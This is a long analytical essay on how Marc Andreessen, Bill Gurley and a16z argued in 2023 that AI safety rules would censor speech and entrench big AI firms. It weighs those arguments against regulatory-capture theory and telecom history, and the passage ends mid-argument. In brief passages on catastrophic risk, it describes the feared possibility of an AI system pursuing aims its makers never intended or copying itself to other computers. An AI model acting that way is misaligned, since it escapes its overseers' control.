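# Venture capitalists' 2023 manifestos against AI safety: the censorship and regulatory capture arguments

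## What the investors were answering in 2023

In 2023 a handful of American technology investors began to argue publicly against proposals to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for the sake of safety. The most prominent was Marc Andreessen, who co-created the Mosaic web browser and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Their two main arguments were that safety rules would shield the biggest AI companies from competition, and that the rules would extend to AI the censorship the investors believed social media companies already practised.

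The investors were responding to a run of events that began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2023 the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was asking the US Senate to license firms like his own. The investors, including a16z, also had a financial stake in the outcome.

### What a16z had at stake

A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies in return for part-ownership. The money comes mostly from university endowments, pension plans and sovereign wealth funds. Andreessen described the firm's two sources of income to Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. The firm collects an annual management fee, a percentage of the money it manages, whether or not the investments do well. It also takes carried interest, a share of any profit.

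a16z manages so much money that its fees alone are large. Newcomer and Mathews (2022), in *Inside Andreessen Horowitz's grand plans to scale its venture capital firm*, reported that the firm had $55 billion under management at the end of 2021, more than three times the 2020 figure. One of its crypto funds charged a fee of 2.5%, or $50 million a year on a $2 billion fund. From that rate they estimated that a16z collected about $500 million a year in total fees. The estimate is rough (2.5% of the $35 billion they say the firm had raised would be nearer $875 million), but fees on this scale explain why critics accused a16z of "stacking fees", or raising so much money that it could profit without picking good companies. Andreessen replied to Thompson that he and his partners keep a smaller share of the fees than is usual in the industry and spend the rest on a staff of more than 500 who work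 with the companies they back. He said this makes the firm "a levered bet on the future".

The carried interest depends on a few enormous successes. In 2013 a16z led a $25 million investment in Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, at a valuation of $125 million. When Coinbase listed its shares in April 2021, a16z distributed $4 billion of them to its investors. One success this large can make up for many failures, so the greater danger for an investor is missing it. Andreessen told Thompson much the same, that missing things or giving up on them too early would ruin his firm. A rule that delays new companies, or stops some from starting, therefore hurts a firm like a16z more than it would hurt an investor in established businesses.

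In the spring of 2023, AI was the obvious place to look for another investment as successful as Coinbase. On 23 March, Wang (2023), an investor at a16z, announced in *Investing in Character.AI* that the firm would lead the company's first major funding round and that she would join its board. Character.AI's users invent chatbot characters and talk to them. Wang reported that they spent an average of two hours a day on the site and had made 2.7 million characters in five months. The company had trained its language model (the software that produces the replies) from scratch, so a rule about who may train such models could in principle have applied to it. The firm also invested in Mistral, which develops open-source models that anyone may download and alter. Midha, a venture partner at a16z, praised Mistral for picking up "where other AI labs and big companies have left off".

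That fits how a16z likes to describe itself, as a firm that backs challengers against giants, but its holdings are more mixed. Fortune (2025) listed a16z among the investors in that year's funding round for OpenAI, the company Andreessen's readers would have had in mind as the giant. Andreessen has also sat on the board of Meta since June 2008, according to Meta's own list of directors. Meta is not a startup, and it develops some of the most widely used AI models. By the end of 2023 the press had noticed the overlap. *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* (Meyer, 2023) paired Andreessen with Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director who had co-founded an AI company.

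The firm was also heavily invested in crypto. Miller (2022) reported that a16z raised a new $4.5 billion crypto fund in May 2022, the industry's largest up to then, which brought its total for digital assets to $7.6 billion. Coinbase's shares fell by about 80% that year, and a16z's crypto fund had lost 40% of its value by the end of June. By then a16z was already lobbying in Washington for rules friendlier to crypto, so it came to the AI debate with some practice in fighting regulators. Thompson asked Andreessen whether he now wished he had used less of his reputation on crypto and saved more for the argument about AI. Andreessen rejected the premise and said that whatever influence the firm had came from backing founders consistently, in good years and bad.

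### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that responds to typed questions and instructions in fluent prose. Within weeks it had tens of millions of users, and Microsoft and Google rushed to release their own chatbots.

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse some requests, and people familiar with arguments about social media saw a resemblance to content moderation. Online platforms employ "trust and safety" teams to limit abuse, hate speech, fraud and other harmful content, for example by deleting posts and suspending accounts. Critics on the right had complained for years that these teams silenced legitimate opinion. Andreessen knew the subject as a Meta director, and a16z had put close to $400 million into Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022.

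The people who worried most about AI in 2023 had something else in mind. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter in which it asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree, governments should step in and impose the pause. Musk signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field. (The a16z announcement about Character.AI came out the next day.)

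The letter was based on the idea of catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. People might misuse an AI system, for instance to help them design a dangerous virus. Or the system itself might pursue an aim its makers never intended, and be too capable for anyone to stop. The worry was about what the methods behind the chatbots of 2023 would produce if the laboratories kept making their systems larger at the same pace. Hardly anyone claimed that those chatbots could already cause such a catastrophe.

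On 16 May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Asked what rules he would write, he proposed a new federal agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted the agency to set safety standards, with tests for dangerous abilities such as a model copying itself to other computers, and independent auditors to check that companies complied.

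AI licensing generally means that a developer needs the government's permission to build or release certain AI systems, much as a drug maker in the United States needs approval before selling a new medicine. Most businesses can sell a product without such permission, and the courts or a regulator act if it does harm. The effect of licensing depends heavily on which systems need a licence. Altman said that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, and a high enough threshold would have covered only OpenAI, Google and perhaps two or three others. But computing power gets cheaper, so a threshold that only giants reach in one year may be within a startup's means a few years later. Altman's proposal did not settle who would move the threshold, or when.

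Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the modern field. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, so the heads of three leading AI companies were now warning the public about the technology they were building. Altman had also just asked for a licensing agency. Readers could see all this as sincere or as strategic. Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World* appeared a week later, on 6 June.

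### Andreessen's own account of why he wrote

At the end of the month, Andreessen told Thompson why he had written the essay. *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) highlights his phrase "hysterical freakout". Andreessen said that people may hold whatever opinions they like about AI, and that he could have tolerated the panic had it remained a matter of opinion. But he said it had reached Washington, Brussels and other capitals, and that with people demanding new laws "under conditions of hysteria", he "couldn't just let that continue".

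Andreessen's model for this was COVID. In April 2020 he wrote *It's Time to Build* out of anger that New York City had run short of protective equipment and was asking the public for rain ponchos. He later came to believe that most of that year's public health rules were useless and that officials clung to them after the evidence had changed. Some of what he told Thompson, such as that masks do nothing against an airborne virus, goes well beyond what the research supports. But he came away expecting frightened governments to make bad rules and then keep them, which explains the tone of his 2023 essay.

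Andreessen gave the scientists who had signed the warnings as one of his reasons for becoming "more vocal". The public naturally listens when the inventors of a technology say it may be dangerous, and Andreessen thought this was a mistake. His example was nuclear physics, whose leading figures he considered superb physicists but hopeless judges of what their work would do to society. Thompson asked whether the same objection applied to Andreessen, whose own authority came from Netscape. Andreessen replied that he was arguing for humility, not making forecasts, and that he wanted to go one step at a time and fix problems as they appeared. Thompson was not quite satisfied, and pointed out that Andreessen put no such limit on the good that AI might do. This is a fair point, since calling AI potentially the most beneficial advance since fire is also a forecast.

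Andreessen also argued that the fears were unscientific, because nobody had stated them in a form that a test could prove wrong. When Thompson asked what would change his mind, Andreessen said people should be alarmed if an AI system began building its own chip factories or hired a hitman to kill him. That would be a test of sorts, but those who feared catastrophe wanted rules in place before an AI system could do such things.

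It is hard to say how far to trust this account. Thompson was a friendly questioner who said more than once that he mostly agreed. When he raised the cynical reading, that a venture capitalist has investments to defend, Andreessen talked about the technology industry's duty to explain itself and did not address the investments. Andreessen had said earlier that, as a regulated investment adviser, he avoids naming particular companies, and that he times his public statements so that they are "palatable for the people who rely on me". None of this shows that he was insincere. An investor who believes in a technology will tend to invest in it, and his stake then gives him a reason to go on believing.

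His picture of the balance of power was partly right. Supporters of regulation had dominated the spring's headlines, but Shin noted that no AI regulation was yet in force. There was only a proposal in the European Union and Altman's appeal to Congress. The investors also soon got a hearing. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*, by October Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was listening to Andreessen, who was due at Schumer's AI forum on 24 October.

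### The documents

Andreessen had been defending AI before any of this. The archive of Andreessen's newsletter contains two posts from early March 2023 on why AI would not cause unemployment, and another named after Frédéric Bastiat's old satire in which candle makers petition the government to protect them from the sun. The idea that businesses use the law against their competitors was therefore on his mind before Altman went to the Senate. The texts that made the case against AI safety rules came later:

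- 6 June 2023: Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words on the benefits of AI and the motives of those who want to restrict it.
- September 2023: a conference talk by Bill Gurley, of the venture firm Benchmark, on regulatory capture, the state in which a regulation or agency serves the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public.
- 16 October 2023: Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a broader creed with a list of enemies and an open debt to accelerationism, the belief that technology should advance as fast as possible.
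- November 2023: a letter to President Biden from a16z and others, who feared that his executive order on AI of 30 October would burden open-source developers.
- December 2023: a post by Horowitz, who announced that the firm would support political candidates according to their stance on technology.
- 5 July 2024: *The Little Tech Agenda*, in which Andreessen and Horowitz set out a political programme for startups.

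Five of the six come wholly or partly from a16z. The sixth is Gurley's, and he was not an ally of the firm. Newcomer and Mathews recall that in a 2015 magazine profile, Andreessen compared himself to Jerry Seinfeld and Gurley to Newman, Seinfeld's nemesis on the sitcom.

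## The argument that safety rules serve the big AI companies

Before turning to regulation, Andreessen (2023) predicts in *Why AI Will Save the World* that AI will bring a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist, higher wages, and fewer deaths in war, because commanders with AI advisers will make better decisions. He calls developing AI a moral obligation. He then has to explain why so many people in the spring of 2023, including some of the technology's inventors, were asking governments to restrain it. His explanation takes only a few paragraphs, but it contains the core of the investors' economic case against safety rules.

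### From moral panic to cartel

Andreessen begins by arguing that every new technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the Internet, has set off a moral panic, in which people convince one another that it will destroy society. As evidence, he cites Pessimists Archive, a project that documents past alarms of this kind. He acknowledges that many new technologies have had bad results, but argues that a panic inflates a concern that may be legitimate until it is harder to deal with. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology and, if so, where they appear in the archive. His question is a good one because a collection of false alarms cannot show how often such alarms are false.

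Andreessen says people are using the panic over AI to demand new laws, and he sorts them into two groups. "Baptists" are reformers who sincerely believe that only new rules can prevent a disaster ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). "Bootleggers" are opportunists who profit when the rules shut out their competitors. For AI, he says, the Bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors" protected from competition by startups and open source. He doesn't name anyone, but Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three weeks earlier.

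Andreessen then argues that the Bootleggers win. He thinks the Baptists are too naive to notice what is happening and the Bootleggers are cynical enough to exploit it, so a reform that begins as a public cause ends up protecting the largest firms. The only evidence he gives in the essay is the banking reform that followed the 2008 financial crisis.

He does not explain how a safety rule would produce a cartel, but it could happen because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company needs lawyers, auditors and safety staff whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a startup that has raised $10 million would have nothing left to operate on. Open-source projects would also have trouble getting licensed, because anyone may alter the model and pass it on, and it is unclear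 who would apply for the licence. With fewer rivals, the licensed companies could charge more and improve their products more slowly.

Andreessen's worry about a cartel also bears on his argument that AI will not make inequality worse. He says that AI's owners will want to sell to everyone on the planet, much as Tesla used the money from an expensive sports car to build cheaper cars, so customers will end up with most of the value. But he adds that the companies "have to function in a free market". A cartel would violate that condition, and his conclusion about inequality would no longer follow.

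### Yandle's Baptists and Bootleggers

Andreessen took his two groups from the economist Bruce Yandle, who was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission when he introduced them in 1983. In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls joining a government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators economics, but many already knew it. The companies surprised him more, because they did not always oppose the costly rules he was reviewing and sometimes feared he would get rid of them. He concluded that businesses often want regulation because it can protect them from competition, new technology and losses, while the public believes the rules exist for its benefit.

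His example was the Sunday closing law, which shuts bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like it too, because they have no legal competition that day. Regulators are content because the law is easy to administer.

Andreessen uses national Prohibition in the 1920s as his example instead of Sunday closing laws. An Independent Institute review of Yandle's later book also credits the 1983 article with drawing on both. But a Sunday law leaves the trade legal six days a week and shifts one day's sales to other sellers, while Prohibition abolished the legal trade. AI licensing as Altman described it would be closer to a Sunday law, since AI would remain on sale and the rule would affect who may sell it. The analogy is loose with either example, because a bootlegger profits by breaking the law and a licensed AI company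 would profit by obeying it.

Yandle's later examples fit AI better. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) restates his theory that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, because neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone. Yandle added that the profiteers care mostly about a rule's details. Bootleggers, for instance, want to limit competition and have no objection to drinking, so they would never support a ban on Sunday drinking. The groups do not have to conspire. A later Cato Institute article describes them as working together "explicitly or implicitly", and Andreessen does not allege a secret deal between the AI companies and the people who fear extinction.

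Yandle's warning signs include rules that prescribe a particular technology, stricter requirements for newcomers than for existing firms, and grandfather clauses, which exempt firms already in business. An AI law would show one of these signs if it exempted models already on the market or required a testing method that only the largest laboratories could carry out. Altman's threshold, if set high enough, would have neither feature.

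Two of Yandle's cases show that his theory is little help in judging whether a rule is good, because companies can profit from both good rules and bad ones. The Clean Air Act of 1977 required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, costly devices that clean the exhaust, even if the plant burned clean coal. Producers of dirty coal in the eastern United States celebrated, since a plant that had to buy a scrubber anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner coal from the West. The industry's influence made the rule less effective at cleaning the air. In the early 1990s, courts and regulators closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers to protect the northern spotted owl. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with land of its own, had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres. Lumber prices soared, and the company earned $86.6 million in one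 quarter, 81% more than a year before. Yandle counts this as another success for the Bootleggers, and it was, but the environmentalists also got the federal forest closed to loggers, as they had asked.

Yandle was also less sure than Andreessen that the Bootleggers win. He wrote in 1983 that protective rules can collapse when technology or prices change, as had happened in telephones and air travel. He ended the article by noting that after a century or more of agitation "the saloon is still with us" and usually open on Sundays.

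### Stigler's theory of regulation

Andreessen's confidence is closer to that of the University of Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* in 1971 that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. Most people who use the phrase "regulatory capture" have his idea in mind, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used it in the article.

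Stigler starts from the state's power to force people to do things, which no company has. An industry may want the state to use this power in four ways: to pay it subsidies, to keep out new competitors, to suppress substitutes (as butter producers wanted for margarine) and to fix prices. Keeping out competitors is usually worth more than a subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. Stigler's example is the oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. The companies still preferred the quotas, since they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner. In air travel, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

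Voters put up with this because each loses too little from the oil quotas to make learning about them worth the effort, while the oil companies have billions at stake. Stigler took part of this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, who, as ProMarket (2021) explains, held that a small group of producers can organise more easily than a large number of consumers. The AI industry of 2023 seems to fit this argument well, with a few leading companies and many millions of users.

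Part of Stigler's article fits poorly with Andreessen's argument. Stigler thought politics gives small firms more influence than they would have in an unregulated market, since legislators listen to them too. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day and the largest only 3.8%. His theory therefore supports the fear that rules will harm companies that do not exist yet, which have nobody to lobby for them. It gives much less support to the fear that existing small companies will lose out to giants, particularly if their backers are as well connected as a16z.

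Stigler's evidence was also thin. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where its members were more numerous and more concentrated in cities. He found some support for this, but more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust". His other test concerned the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. Pressure from farmers and railways would explain the first two findings. The third is what we would expect if officials simply wanted to protect the roads.

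Cary Coglianese makes further objections in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation*. He thinks the words "as a rule" claim too much, and that Stigler treats an industry as a single body when its members often want different rules. During the 1970s and early 1980s, the United States also abolished much of its control over entry and prices in airlines, trucking, natural gas and telecommunications, although Stigler's theory implies that incumbents wanted those controls. The theory also does not easily explain the extensive consumer and environmental rules that the country adopted in the 1970s. Coglianese still thinks that Stigler was right about the power of business, and that it would be naive to explain regulation by the public interest alone.

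A milder version of the theory withstands this criticism. According to the Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman has argued that a rule can be good for health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. American drug makers must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which is expensive, and large companies can afford this far more easily than small ones. One can accept this and still want medicines tested. Whether the added safety justifies the loss of competition depends on how dangerous the product is.

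### The argument on the merits

Andreessen writes that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and he concedes that the Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". This concedes more than he suggests. If AI had a one in ten chance of killing everyone, most people would accept a cartel as the lesser evil and try to write the rule so that the companies gained as little as possible. The capture argument supports having no rule only if the danger is very small, so his case against safety rules depends on what he says about the danger itself.

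Andreessen argues that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is a "category error", because AI is not alive. Animals and people evolved in a struggle to survive, he says, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, so it has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He also objects that nobody has put the fear in a testable form, a point he later repeated to Thompson. He writes that when he asks for a test, the only answer he mostly gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!" He rejects the precautionary principle, the view that governments should restrict an activity that may cause serious harm before anyone has proved the harm, because some of the people who applied it to AI were prepared to accept airstrikes on data centres.

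The toaster comparison works against the idea of a film robot that hates people. It is less convincing against what the people who signed the warnings mostly feared, a system that pursues an aim its makers never intended. A system can do that without being alive, just as a chess program pursues checkmate. The demand for a testable hypothesis is reasonable, but a claim that nobody can test yet may still be true. Altman's proposal to test models for dangerous abilities was also one way to find out whether the danger was near.

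Andreessen then takes up four more risks. He dismisses the fear that AI will produce harmful speech as the work of "thought police". He attributes the fear of mass unemployment to the old fallacy that there is only a fixed amount of work to do. Machines make goods cheaper, he argues, and people spend what they save on other things, which creates new jobs. He has already answered the worry about inequality with his argument about competition. He accepts the last risk, that bad people will use AI to do bad things.

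Andreessen would deal with misuse through existing law. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, and he says he knows of no proposed misuse that is legal. He anticipates the objection that prosecution comes too late, and answers that governments should use AI for defence, for instance in cybersecurity and against biological attacks. He thinks restricting the technology itself would take a world government that monitored every computer, because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and code. Relying on existing law is plausible for fraud, because fraud is common, police can investigate it and courts can order compensation. The argument is much weaker for an engineered pandemic, since no prosecution would undo one. Misuse is one of the two routes to catastrophe described in the 2023 warnings, and here Andreessen and the Baptists agree that the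 danger exists but disagree about what to do.

### Credit, salaries and a cult

Andreessen also questions the motives of people who believe in AI risk, which he says he "would normally not do." He suggests that one motive is vanity, quoting the mathematician John von Neumann on Robert Oppenheimer, who regretted his part in building the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." A person who warns that his invention may end the world is also claiming that he has invented something important. Andreessen advises readers to watch what the builders of AI do and ignore what they say. This is a fair point about executives who signed the extinction statement and went back to work on larger models, but it does not fit Hinton, who left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. The essay itself links to a newspaper report of his departure.

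Andreessen also points to money, writing that there is now a profession of AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers and that "they are paid to be doomers". He suggests that anyone with a salary or grant for spreading panic is probably a Bootlegger, and his links lead to a Stanford report, a Brookings article and a grant announcement from an Oxford institute, among others. Jacobs followed the Stanford link and found researchers who already worked at the university and described many benefits of AI as well as some causes for concern. He called the charge "a plain old lie". The charge also confuses cause and effect. People who think a volcano may erupt are more likely to become volcanologists, and their salaries don't affect the danger. Still, an organisation that raises money to fight a danger has a reason not to find that the danger is small, so some scepticism about its warnings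 is sensible.

Andreessen's harshest charge is that concern about AI risk has become a cult. He says California has produced thousands of cults, some of them violent, and that this one has attracted industry experts and rich donors, including until recently Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. He links to a first-person account of life around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky works. He then quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming fundamental transformation of society, and inserts AI references in square brackets, so that the "dramatic events" believers expect become AI bans, airstrikes on data centres and even nuclear strikes.

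Andreessen bases the claim about violence mainly on Yudkowsky, who wrote in *Time* in March 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on training large models. Jacobs objected that Yudkowsky is "scarcely a typical critic", and the extinction statement that Altman and Hinton signed contained no such proposal. The definition is also loose enough to include Andreessen himself, who expects AI to help cure all diseases and reach the stars, and predicts that if it ever replaced all human labour the economy would spiral up to "a material utopia". Some of the communities he had in mind may well have been unhealthy, as former members have said. That is a reason to be careful about what such groups do to their members, but it is very little evidence about what AI systems will do.

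### What Andreessen wanted instead

The essay ends with a five-part plan. Big AI companies should be free to build as fast and aggressively as they can, but governments must not protect them from competition. Startups should have the same freedom, but no government help. Open-source AI should face "no regulatory barriers". Governments should work with companies to use AI for defence and against problems such as disease and malnutrition. The United States and its allies should use the full power of companies, scientists and governments to win "absolute global dominance" in AI. Andreessen considers a Chinese victory the greatest risk because he believes the Communist Party wants to use AI to control populations, and he adopts Ronald Reagan's "We win, they lose" strategy from the Cold War.

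Parts of Andreessen's plan are in tension with each other. A government that puts its full power behind American AI will probably choose companies to work with, and the largest are the obvious candidates. Jacobs suspected that Andreessen welcomes government money and objects only to regulation. Andreessen also assumes that only regulation could create a cartel. Training the most capable models already cost more than nearly any startup could raise, so a few companies might dominate without the state's help, and his only answer to that is competition from startups and open source. He also uses the precautionary reasoning about China that he rejects elsewhere, since nobody had proved that China would win either.

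The essay became the firm's standing position. Ten days after it was published, Andreessen and Casado (2023) discussed why the free market should decide the future of AI in *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado*, which a16z rereleased in January 2026. An early 2024 copy of the firm's AI page describes the essay as a "counterpoint to the moral panic" influencing policy, and a16z later placed it beside *The Little Tech Agenda*.

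### Whose motives count

There is a simple way to work out how much a motive should matter. By Bayes' rule, hearing a warning should multiply the odds that a danger is real by the following ratio:

(chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real) ÷ (chance of hearing it if the danger is not real)

A pure Bootlegger would issue the warning whether or not the danger was real, so the likelihood ratio is one and the warning doesn't change the odds. A listener who discovers that a witness is a Bootlegger should therefore return to what he believed before the witness spoke, but he has no reason to conclude that the danger is imaginary. If Andreessen's charges were all true, they would be grounds for disregarding some people's testimony, and we would need other evidence to decide whether the danger is real.

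The same test applies to him. TIME noted that he had invested heavily in the future he was selling: a16z had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, with bets that ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. He did not hide this, and the essay closes by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. But he never considers whether he belongs in his own scheme. The working paper *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) calls Yandle's pattern universal and applies it to a period of deregulation, so a campaign against rules can also have both groups. The programmers who sincerely believe in open-source software would be the Baptists, and the investors whose companies avoid the cost of compliance would be the Bootleggers.

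He had financial interests on both sides. TIME's list of the firm's investments included OpenAI, and a licensing system that protected OpenAI might have made that investment more valuable. Outsiders cannot calculate how that gain compares with the harm to the firm's startups, and the answer would not settle whether the argument is correct.

When Andreessen appeared on Stratechery that summer, Thompson said he was usually wary of interviewing venture capitalists because they find it hard not to "talk one's book", or promote their own investments. Andreessen answered sarcastically that none of Thompson's other guests did this and that everybody else was "pure as the driven snow". The researchers he had called paid doomers could fairly have given the same answer.

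## Telecom and banking history as evidence against AI licensing

Andreessen's essay cites one precedent for what AI rules would do, the 2010 banking reform. Bill Gurley offered several more in "2,851 Miles", a talk named after the distance from Silicon Valley to Washington. He gave it in September 2023 at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference tied to a technology podcast. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) describes him getting the audience to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!", his summary of Stigler's argument.

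Gurley said he had no interest in government until one of his companies needed help from a congressman. According to TubeGraph, which publishes automated podcast summaries, a Washington lawyer arranged a meeting on condition that each guest bring $5,000, then suggested that their spouses write cheques too, whether or not the spouses attended. After two more such encounters, he stopped meeting congressmen.

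He used his cases to argue against the agency that Altman had proposed in May. TubeGraph attributes to him the view that requiring AI software to meet standards before release would threaten Silicon Valley's existence, because software would become an industry run from Washington, like pharmaceuticals or defence. He also accused the leading AI companies of "spreading a negative open-source message" because open source was their biggest threat. Mollman's article contains some support for this accusation. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said in March that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for keeping its models closed. His remark explains why OpenAI kept its own models secret, but it does not show that the company wanted the law to stop others from publishing theirs.

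### Phones and city wireless

Tropos Networks, one of Gurley's first investments, made equipment that could provide wireless internet access across a city. Mayors liked the idea of free service, and Philadelphia planned a network. Verizon and Comcast then lobbied the Pennsylvania legislature for a law to protect their business. Gurley said that within two years the phone and cable companies had gotten municipal broadband outlawed in more than 22 states.

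Of his cases, this one comes closest to plain capture, because the companies sought the law and it kept out a competitor. A city may be making a mistake when it risks taxpayers' money on a network, but that is a weak reason for a state to forbid it. Still, the law did not end Philadelphia's network. The city got an exemption, and the internet provider EarthLink built the network, then abandoned it in 2008 because it was losing money. Some of the other states' restrictions were older than Philadelphia's plan. Missouri's dated from 1997, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2004.

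Gurley's second telecoms case was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which Congress passed to increase competition and speed up new technology. He said the four largest companies' market share rose from 48% to 85% afterward, while telecom equipment fell from 15% of venture investment to less than 1% within a decade.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was a bargain between two sets of incumbents. After the break-up of AT&T in 1984, the regional "Baby Bells" had monopolies on local telephone lines, while AT&T, MCI and others competed for long-distance calls. The Act let the Bells sell long-distance service once they had completed a 14-point checklist that opened their local networks to competitors. A senator who had helped write the bill told a later U.S. Senate hearing that the Bells' representatives came in every Friday for two years and the long-distance companies every Tuesday. Safari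 Books Online's *Impact of the Telecommunications Act of 1996* reports that the Bells gave $2.3 million to congressional campaigns in the six months before passage, while the three largest long-distance carriers gave $2.1 million. Because the two groups wanted opposite things, it's hard to say that "the industry" acquired this law.

New companies entered slowly at first. A year after the reform, Los Angeles Times' *Was Telecommunications Reform Just Another Act?* found AT&T and MCI selling local service to households in only one state. But according to a U.S. Senate hearing, the number of competitive local carriers grew from 94 in 1996 to 355 in 1998. Most of them then failed. Brookings' *The End of the Road for Long Distance Companies* explains that AT&T and MCI could not survive on long distance alone against the Bells and mobile phones. When SBC, one of the Bells, was buying AT&T, Carlson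 (2005) wrote in *Telecom Deals Create Buzz* that the Bells "merged rather than competed".

Gurley is right that the industry became concentrated and that the Act failed at much of what Congress intended, but it is less clear that the Act caused the concentration. The provision the Bells least wanted was the one that forced them to share their lines, and the mergers that followed went ahead only because regulators approved them. One could as easily conclude that the government was too lenient about mergers. The period in which equipment investment fell also includes the telecom crash of 2000 to 2002, which would have scared off investors under any law.

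National market share is also a poor measure of consumer choice. In 1996 each Bell had a modest share of the national market, but a typical household could buy local service from only one of them. Ten years later the companies were fewer and larger, but many households could choose between the phone company, the cable company and a mobile network.

Two people who worked on telecom policy at the time disagree about how much credit the government deserves for that. In a16z's *Beyond Preemption*, Blair Levin, then at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), recalls that the agency stopped the Bells from charging mobile companies and internet providers high fees for connecting to their lines. He thinks this regulation, which favoured newcomers, was critical to the growth of both. Adam Thierer, then an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, argues that the best results came where Congress left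 a technology alone, as it mostly did with computing. Levin counts 110 sets of rules that the FCC had to write. That fits the complaint in *Are We Deregulating Telephone Services?* (Crandall, 1997) that the Act opened markets while extending a regulatory system that had already failed.

The conversation appears on a16z's policy site, where the firm presents the Act as a model for a national AI law. Gurley considered the same Act a clear failure. Investors who agree about AI licensing can evidently draw opposite lessons from one law, so we should be careful about how much we conclude from it.

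Gurley's fear has better telecoms precedents. The Cato Institute argues that the Radio Act of 1927 let commercial broadcasters turn a new market into a cartel by blocking entry, and that the Communications Act of 1934 made this permanent. Blank (2023), in *Even the Smartest VCs Sometimes Get it Wrong*, points to AT&T, which argued in 1921 that telephone service was a natural monopoly. The government agreed, and the monopoly lasted 63 years. Blank, a veteran Silicon Valley entrepreneur, suspects the AI companies also went to Congress to lock in their lead. In both cases, unlike under the 1996 Act, the government decided who could enter the market, as it would under AI licensing.

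### Health records, worked through

Gurley's most specific accusation concerned Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. In 2009, he said, Barack Obama put Epic's chief executive, Judith Faulkner, a major donor, on a health technology council as its only corporate representative. That year's economic stimulus contained the HITECH Act, which paid doctors $44,000 each to buy record-keeping software, at a total cost of $38 billion, and another $17,000 for showing they used it. A federal office decided which features the software needed, and according to TubeGraph, Gurley speculated that its list mirrored Epic's product. The Justice Department then collected $155 million, $145 million and $57 million from three of Epic's smaller competitors.

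Gurley explains the harm well. Startups usually enter a market with a simple product that does a few things well or cheaply, and add features as they grow. A long list of required features makes that impossible.

To show that Epic captured the programme, though, we would need evidence that Epic influenced the rules, that the rules favoured Epic over its competitors, and that Epic would have done worse without them. Faulkner had a seat on the council and gave money, which gave her the opportunity to influence the rules. To show that she used it, we would want drafts, submissions or minutes in which Epic asked for a feature and officials then required it. It would also help to know which of Epic's competitors already had the same features. If they all did, the list protected big vendors from startups but did nothing for Epic in particular.

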